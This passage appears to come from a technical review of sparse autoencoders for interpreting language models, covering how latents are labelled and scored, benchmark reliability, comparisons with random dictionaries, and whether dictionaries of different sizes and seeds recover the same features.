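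A label can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well, although most uses of the word do not activate the latent. If five test passages contain "don't stop" and five are random, a model given only the label "stop" will probably classify all ten correctly, because random passages rarely contain the word. To expose the mistake, the test must include passages that fit the label but do not activate the latent.

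Even when such a passage turns up, the label may be too broad, or the latent may fail to activate on some passages that it should. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this ambiguity by not using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it for ten new ones of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

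They applied this to a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new passages were good imitations. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of those that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

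About 6% of these well-labelled latents failed to activate in at least half of the cases where they should have. Most did much better, but the sample was favourable. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were rarely active or needed a long context, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 they had drawn. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It fell for Matryoshka autoencoders too, although they are designed to help with large dictionaries.

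This kind of label also describes only the texts that activate a latent, not the latent's effect on the model's output. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats explanations based on outputs as a second family of methods.

### The part that is not rebuilt

An autoencoder never rebuilds a real activation exactly. The activation is the reconstruction plus an error vector:

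$$h = \hat{h} + e$$

In Bussmann and colleagues' comparison, the error $e$ accounted for 28% to 30% of the variance with 40 active latents. Researchers who want to study a latent without disturbing the rest of the model usually add $e$ back after changing the latent, as Chanin and colleagues did in their first-letter experiments. The model then behaves normally, but part of what it uses remains unexplained.

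The error can look small or large depending on the measure. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and replaced the real activations with its reconstructions. The autoencoder preserved 98.2% of the model's performance by a common measure that compares the resulting damage with the damage from setting the residual stream to zero. But zeroing the stream is so damaging that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated the compute needed to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the autoencoder in place, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

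Wider dictionaries leave a smaller error and pick up features that narrower ones miss. This improvement may have a limit, since Gao and colleagues could predict the error at different sizes much better when their formula included a minimum error that remains at any size. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. If some features are not single directions, like the circle for days of the week, part of the error may also come from representing them as a list of directions.

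An autoencoder with no reconstruction error could still reveal nothing about the model. With an unlimited dictionary, it could give every possible activation its own latent and rebuild each one perfectly from that latent alone, making it as sparse and as accurate as possible. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers still have no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality.

### From small models to model families

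Shu and colleagues trace the use of sparse autoencoders on language models to late 2023, when Anthropic applied them to small transformers. In 2024 Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found latents for fairly abstract concepts such as "sycophantic praise". Its largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million were alive. The rest were dead, meaning that they practically never activate and so waste computation.

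OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, also from 2024, was half that size, with 16 million latents, but few of them were dead. Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and added a term to the loss that trained dead latents to rebuild part of the error. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without such measures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent autoencoder, which used them. Training used activations from 40 billion tokens.

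Outside researchers could not run these experiments on proprietary models. Gemma Scope, also released in 2024, provided ready-made autoencoders for an open model, and another group did the same for Meta's Llama 3.1. Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 and covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind said it trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total and stored about 110 petabytes of data, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. The largest Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have about a million latents, far fewer than the largest dictionaries of 2024.

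The release also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of several layers at once, so that one latent can represent a feature spread across them.

Users still have to choose a dictionary size and a sparsity. For most work on the residual stream, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active per token. In the first Gemma Scope, the latents that most cleanly detected a word's first letter appeared in dictionaries that averaged about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Latents in sparser dictionaries tended to miss words that began with the right letter, while those in denser dictionaries tended to respond to words that began with other letters.

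## Tests against known features and random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model represents, so researchers can't directly check whether a dictionary is correct. Instead, they score dictionaries on tasks that a good one should do well, train autoencoders on artificial data whose features they chose, or compare trained dictionaries with partly random ones.

### What SAEBench measures

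The usual set of tasks is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). It has eight measures, all of them indirect.

| Measure | What the test does | Why it is indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Puts the reconstruction into the model and checks how well it still predicts text | A dictionary of the wrong parts can preserve predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Scores a latent's label by how well it predicts which passages activate the latent | A latent can be easy to describe without mattering to the model |
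| Sparse probing | Predicts a labelled concept from the one, two or five latents most associated with it | Some latents in a large dictionary will match a concept by chance |
| Absorption | Looks for words on which the latent for their first letter fails to activate | It covers one known fault |
| RAVEL | Copies latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French | An edit can work without using the model's own units |
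| Spurious correlation removal | Trains a probe on data where profession and gender coincide, then ablates the latents for gender | It measures the effect on a probe, not on the model |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Ablates the latents for one class and checks that only that class's probe gets worse | The same |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents linked to biology and checks that the model loses only that knowledge | The model must know the subject well to begin with |

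Karvonen and colleagues applied these measures to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. At the usual sparsities, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures, although TopK and BatchTopK gave better reconstructions. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the scores into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary. The labelled concepts involve only a small fraction of each dictionary's latents.

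A benchmark like this ranks dictionaries against one another. The winner could still consist mostly of the wrong parts.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made synthetic activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at random strengths. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, about 20 active at a time, so a perfect match between latents and directions was possible.

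For each true feature, they found the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 at a similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. Yet these three designs accounted for about 67% of the variance.

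A rough calculation shows how a dictionary can rebuild activations from the wrong directions. Among 3,200 arbitrary directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation is typically about 70° away. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time with the best direction for what is left, would remove roughly 90%, although an autoencoder can't search step by step like this.

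In real models, some features are far more common than others. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with feature frequencies ranging from about 1 in 16 activations to about 1 in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variance. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. The loss rewards this because, at these frequencies, the most common 9% of features produce about three-fifths of the variance.

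The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. They also ran the four designs on data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 features, some of which can occur only together with a broader "parent" feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails when the features are built as directions is unlikely to work on a real model.

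With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three designs. The four designs ranked in the same order on the variance they explained. Reconstruction was therefore useful for comparing designs on this data, even though a high score did not mean that a design had found the features.

### Partly random dictionaries

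Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Next to ordinary autoencoders they trained three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: each latent's direction is random and stays fixed, but the encoder can learn when to activate it.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts out random and can turn by at most 37°, which keeps its cosine similarity with the start at 0.8 or more. The encoder again learns freely.
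- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.

If the standard tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned the model's features, the ordinary trained autoencoder should score much higher than the restricted versions. In the paper's headline results, the restricted versions score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary one, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, a test of causal editing.

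These figures come from more than one restricted version. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
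| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the fully trained version on probing but not on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing but not on probing. Across both models, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 on probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. The paper's word "match" is therefore too strong for most of the comparisons, though many of the gaps are small.

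Some of the near-ties also occur where none of the dictionaries edited well. The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the first measure and succeed completely on the second. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the restricted ones 0.48 to 0.52. These similar scores are therefore no evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

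At layer 12 the trained autoencoder did edit well, and only the soft-frozen version kept up with it. How much this proves depends on what a 37° turn allows. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 37° of a given feature. So a soft-frozen latent almost certainly can't end up pointing exactly along one. But it can lean towards one. If $r$ is the starting direction and $u$ is a feature at right angles to it, training can reach

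$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn a good deal about the model's features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried a tighter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with any feature. This lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Freezing the directions completely lowered it to 0.55, so at least some of the soft-frozen version's success at editing seems to come from training its directions.

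The encoder also affects the results, because the interpretability and probing tests use only each latent's responses to text. In both decoder versions the encoder learns freely, so each latent can still learn which texts to respond to. With a frozen encoder, the probing score was the lowest of the four, and only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

Still, a dictionary whose directions are entirely random reached 0.69 on probing, so a score of 0.72 is poor evidence that a dictionary's directions are the model's features. A trained dictionary might still contain many real features that don't raise its score. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three restricted versions alongside it and report the gap on every measure.

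### An audit of the benchmark

The closest thing to a reply is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by Chanin (2026), a coauthor of SAEBench. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench data and checked whether the ones that matched the true features better also scored better on the tests.

Sparse probing scores correlated with how well the latents matched the true features, at between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the kind of concept and the number of latents. But a mediocre dictionary can still get a near-perfect probing score. When the probe could use 16 latents to detect a single feature, nearly every autoencoder was more than 99% accurate, while the average similarity of the latents to true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

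Two other measures did much worse. Chanin built a perfect dictionary out of the true features, but it scored below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries on the test for spurious correlation removal. At the usual setting, scores for targeted probe perturbation did not correlate with how well a dictionary matched the true features. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the tests ablated 500 latents, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

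The audit also found that most of the tests are too noisy to distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

Noise affects the comparison with random dictionaries too. Chanin ran the probing test repeatedly on one unchanged autoencoder and calculated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The trained and frozen-decoder versions in the table above differ by less, 0.029, although their scores are somewhat more reliable because they are averaged over three runs. A newer probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect differences of 0.004, so it would be a more sensitive test of random dictionaries.

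### Autoencoders trained on random models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random starting vector for every occurrence of a token.

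They then used a language model to label 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

How can a model that has learned nothing give latents that are easy to label? Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Suppose each token's starting vector is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

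$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same few features are still present but along new directions, so an autoencoder can find them. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in small simulations but did not settle which matters more.

The latents themselves differed, however. In the random models, a latent typically responded to only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The autoencoders had therefore picked up an effect of training that the average label score did not reflect.

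### Giving more weight to the latents that do the most

Averages can also hide differences within a dictionary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that the existing measures have no common goal and propose one: a dictionary should consist of atomic interpretable units, basic parts in terms of which people can explain what a model does. They derive five criteria:

- no two latents stand for the same concept;
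- every concept has a latent;
- each latent stands for only one concept;
- no latent is dead;
- only a few latents are active on any one input.

These five criteria are close to Leask and colleagues' definition of canonical units, but they don't require uniqueness, so two different dictionaries could both meet all five.

Zhang and Wang point out that a few latents contribute a disproportionate share of the total activation strength. They define a latent's dominance as its average share of the total strength of all active latents. If three latents are active on a token at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. In the median autoencoder, which had thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active ones contributed 7.8% of the total strength. A mistake about one of these ten distorts far more explanations than a mistake about a rarely active latent.

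In one test of whether a latent has a single meaning, a language model received the latent's label and three passages on which the latent was weakly, moderately and strongly active. It had to rank the passages by how active the latent was, which random guessing would get right one time in six. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the ranking was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

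That difference is small, and it varied with the autoencoder's design. It was 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK, but there was none for JumpReLU. The language model that did the judging does not seem to be the cause, because Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in 210 autoencoders trained on artificial data, where they could compare the latents directly with known concepts.

Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In one autoencoder for a small Pythia model, a latent active on "the" and another active on possessives such as "whose" had directions with a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the activations raised the model's score for the word "aim" by a similar amount. The two latents look like separate features if judged only by where they were active, since the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common.

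Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, where several latents write nearly the same direction, each in its own set of contexts. The dictionary stays sparse and all its latents stay in use, so the usual measures don't penalise sharding. Someone explaining the model's behaviour would attribute the effect to possessives in one sentence and to "the" in another, and miss what the two cases share.

### A guarantee about predictions

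Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask only whether a dictionary preserves enough of the model's predictions to guarantee something about the model. They leave aside what the latents mean. They first run a calibration sample through the autoencoder and note which latents appear. Then they replace the model's activations with reconstructions that use only those latents, and bound the original model's average loss $R(M)$:

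$$R(M) \le R(P) + \varepsilon + \Delta\eta$$

$R(P)$ is the loss with the restricted reconstructions in place, and $\varepsilon$ is the average change in loss when the autoencoder can use all its latents. $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a latent missing from the calibration sample, and $\Delta$ is the most that such a miss can add to the loss. Further terms allow for sampling error and shrink as the test set grows. The bound is informative if it is lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B.

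At layer 30 of that model, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, for a total of about 7.2. At layer 4 they are 15.71, 10.42 and 0.15, for a total of about 26.3, so no amount of test data could make the bound informative. The bound is also uninformative at layers 8, 12 and 16, but it is informative at layers 20, 24, 28 and 30. Small errors in the early layers grow as later layers process them, and reconstructions are also more accurate at the later layers. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2 Small.

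The bar for passing is low. Llama's most likely next token matched the original model's only 36% of the time with the reconstruction at layer 20, and only 67% of the time even at layer 30. A failure also can't be blamed entirely on the dictionary, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest latents on each token, regardless of which ones the autoencoder's own rule would have kept.

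They also shuffled the dictionary. If a latent was active at strength 3, they gave that strength to a different latent, using the same reassignment throughout. The number of active latents and their strengths stayed the same, but the reconstructions became much worse in all three models they tested. The autoencoder has therefore learned how to pair strengths with directions. But Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that a dictionary with no interpretable latents could be just as sensitive to shuffling. The same is presumably true of a frozen-decoder dictionary, because its encoder learns to work with one set of random directions.

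## Whether autoencoders of different sizes and seeds find the same features

Suppose two autoencoders are trained on the same activations, but with different dictionary sizes or different random starting weights. If autoencoders found canonical units, both would learn the same latents, except for any that didn't fit in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes to test two of the three conditions for canonical units, completeness and atomicity. The simplest way to test the third, uniqueness, is to change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

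### Completeness: moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Their method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again.

Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along a feature's direction. If the smaller dictionary has no latent for that feature, the missing component adds 4 to the squared error, and adding the latent from the larger dictionary removes this error. If the smaller dictionary already has such a latent, the two together contribute 4 instead of 2, so the squared error rises from 0 to 4. Leask and colleagues call an added latent "novel" if it brings new information and a "reconstruction latent" if it repeats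 what the smaller dictionary already has.

Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted the larger dictionary's latents by their cosine similarity to those in the smaller one. On GPT-2, a latent usually lowered the error if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. On Gemma the threshold was about 0.4, so a count of novel latents depends on a threshold that differs between models.

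Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

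A reconstruction latent has to replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary rather than be added to them. Leask and colleagues went from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 in stages, by adding novel latents and swapping groups of similar ones, and the reconstruction improved on average at each stage. The small dictionaries therefore lacked some information altogether. There is no sign that the largest dictionary was complete either, since the error was still falling, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. Part of that fall may come from finer versions of latents that the smaller dictionary already had.

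### Atomicity: splitting, composition and meta-SAEs

In 2023 Anthropic researchers found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. If this were the only effect of size, the latents in larger dictionaries would be closer to indivisible units.

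But Leask and colleagues also found that some latents in larger dictionaries were close to several latents in a smaller one, as if each combined them. The incentive to activate few latents would explain this. With six latents for the three colours and three shapes, a blue square activates two, but with nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs another autoencoder's decoder directions instead of activations. It represented each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary as a combination of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile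 phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. But the four wrong options described random latents, so the general topic would often have been enough to identify the right one.

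The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance of the directions. If the direction for "blue square" were the sum of those for "blue" and "square", and both were meta-latents, they would explain all of that direction's variance. At 55%, a typical direction is about 42° away from the mixture of meta-latents meant to describe it. This is still far better than chance, because the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

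The missing 45% has at least two possible explanations. The meta-dictionary may be too small, or four meta-latents too few, to include all the parts. Or the Einstein latent may combine general concepts such as "scientist" and "German" with something that no mixture of general concepts supplies, such as a feature for Einstein himself. In that case the latent would not be atomic, but a complete list of the model's features would still need an entry for Einstein. The experiment shows that latents share much of their direction with broader ones, but not that they consist entirely of them.

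*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained an autoencoder and a meta-SAE together and penalised latents that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, this separated "too" meaning "excessively" from "too" meaning "also", which an ordinary autoencoder had combined in one latent. The average correlation between latents fell by 7.5% and the average label score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The gain in atomicity is therefore modest, and the strongest penalty increased the correlations instead of reducing them.

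### Uniqueness: changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one across the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it was paired with the same latent both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

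Even with seven more seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no partner in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. A single training run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would want.

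The shared fraction fell when the dictionary had more latents or more of them were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty, matched 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ranked the designs in the opposite order. They measured the average similarity of matched pairs instead of the share above a cut-off, and tuned each design for the highest agreement. On Pythia 160M, TopK and BatchTopK agreed best, with TopK reaching 0.80. The ReLU autoencoder had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average. Rare latents also agreed less within the TopK dictionaries, where average similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequently active.

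A larger study supports Paulo and Belrose's ranking. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds, and also compared several other designs. The table gives their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

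| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU design is the most reproducible here but gives the worst reconstruction.

Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and many of them responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off unstable ones, even when they switched off four times as many unstable latents.

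These latents did not reappear individually, but they lay in much the same subspace in every run. This can happen when a feature occupies a plane, like the circle for days of the week. One run might cover the plane with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each latent is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match, although both runs have found the plane. In artificial data with 20 features in a shared plane, latents for these features reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while latents for the other 80 features reappeared almost every time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

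Their measure also passed a control that label scores had failed. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, so stable latents reflect something the model has learned. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, compared whole networks trained from different seeds. Their toy and vision networks usually matched better when compared by autoencoder latents than by neurons.

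### Making runs agree

Longer training reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. They therefore pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. This requires training several autoencoders, but after brief further training the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents.

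Other groups have tried to make autoencoders find the same features by tying each direction to points derived from the data, training on text that the model itself generated, or making the latents reconstruct the activation in a fixed order. Another approach trains two autoencoders together and pushes them to match. Song and colleagues object that this joint training targets the disagreement without addressing its causes.

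Runs can also agree on a feature that is wrong. If the training objective favours a latent for "blue square", every run may learn it, whether or not it is a true feature. Conversely, two runs can disagree even though both have found the right features. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with twice as many latents as there were features in their artificial data. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, because the spare latents differed. Zhang and Wang note more generally that a dictionary with more latents than the model has concepts must leave some latents unused or give several to the same concept.

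### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that all this variation is compatible with a single underlying list of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features, which they call atoms, from a long list. They then prove that the list is unique if the activations are varied enough, in the sense that no other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, and any shorter dictionary needs at least $2K$ for some activations.

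The nine coloured shapes need one active latent where the atoms need two, but only if blue and square always occur at the same relative strength. If one activation contains both at strength 1 and another contains blue at 2 and square at 1, no single direction can rebuild both activations. The coloured shapes are therefore not a counterexample to the theorem when relative strengths vary. The theorem also requires every combination of $K$ atoms to occur, including blue with red, so it may not apply to real activations, in which many combinations never occur.

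Real dictionaries are smaller than the full list and rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' main theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. A dictionary of $m$ latents that reconstructs well enough, using the right number of active latents, recovers every atom $i$ for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the atom is present, $T(m)$ is the sum of these probabilities for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and more atoms qualify, starting with the most common.

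The guarantee is weak. If an atom's probability is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, $T(m)$ is proportional to $1/m$ and the number of guaranteed atoms is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. A dictionary 256 times as large then guarantees only 16 times as many atoms, although autoencoders recovered many more than the guaranteed number in simulations.

The theory makes three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
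- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents for the features that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary should have separate latents for a broad feature and for its special cases.

The third is the most surprising, because it implies that a broad latent lost to feature splitting should eventually return.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. They trained TopK autoencoders in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger autoencoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders with 16,384 latents trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the baseline.

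To test the third prediction, they looked for latents that matched labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, the two largest dictionaries had the best matches at every level. For the latent that best detected words starting with "a" in one of the models, the table gives the share of words with each beginning that activated it.

| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
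|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had a latent that mixed the two-letter beginning with the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. In the largest dictionary, "a" and the longer beginnings had separate latents. The dip in the middle also disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, so feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

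### How far the two sets of findings conflict

On uniqueness they mostly agree. Peng and colleagues also varied the seed for one of their models, with these results.

| Dictionary size | Latents shared by two seeds | Share of dictionary | Latents not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 92% | 42 |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87% | 532 |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54% | 14,912 |

Paulo and Belrose emphasise the falling share of latents that are shared, while Peng and colleagues emphasise their rising number. According to the theory, the latents that are not shared represent rarer atoms that a still larger dictionary would recover. Common latents were more likely to reappear at other sizes, which fits the theory but would also be expected if rare latents were less well trained because they have fewer training examples.

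The disagreement about atomicity is more serious. Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to contain more combinations, while Peng and colleagues expect the combinations to separate into their component features. Sparsity may account for some of the difference. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. However, Paulo and Belrose found that increasing the number of active latents at a fixed dictionary size made different seeds agree less, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

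A cosine similarity of 0.7 is also weak evidence that two dictionaries have found the same atom. It allows an angle of about 45°, so a latent that mixes "blue" and "square" equally would count as a match for "blue". In Peng and colleagues' example, the mixed "ab" latent in the dictionary of 2,048 latents has a similarity of roughly 0.85 to the separate "ab" latent in the dictionary of 131,072. So some of the matches behind the 70% figure are probably molecules. Comparing when latents are active gave similar figures, 60% and 66%, but this would not show that the "ab" latent is mixed either, because it is active on much the same words as the separate one.

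The overlap between the latents for beginnings with "a" is better evidence that the molecules split into their components. Their median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in the autoencoder with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072, as one would expect if the shared "a" component had moved into its own latent. This result comes from an embedding model, whose vectors summarise whole texts. The residual stream of a language model also carries information that later layers use to predict the next token, and Peng and colleagues leave testing the theory there as the next step.

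## Autoencoders, probes and steering compared on practical tasks

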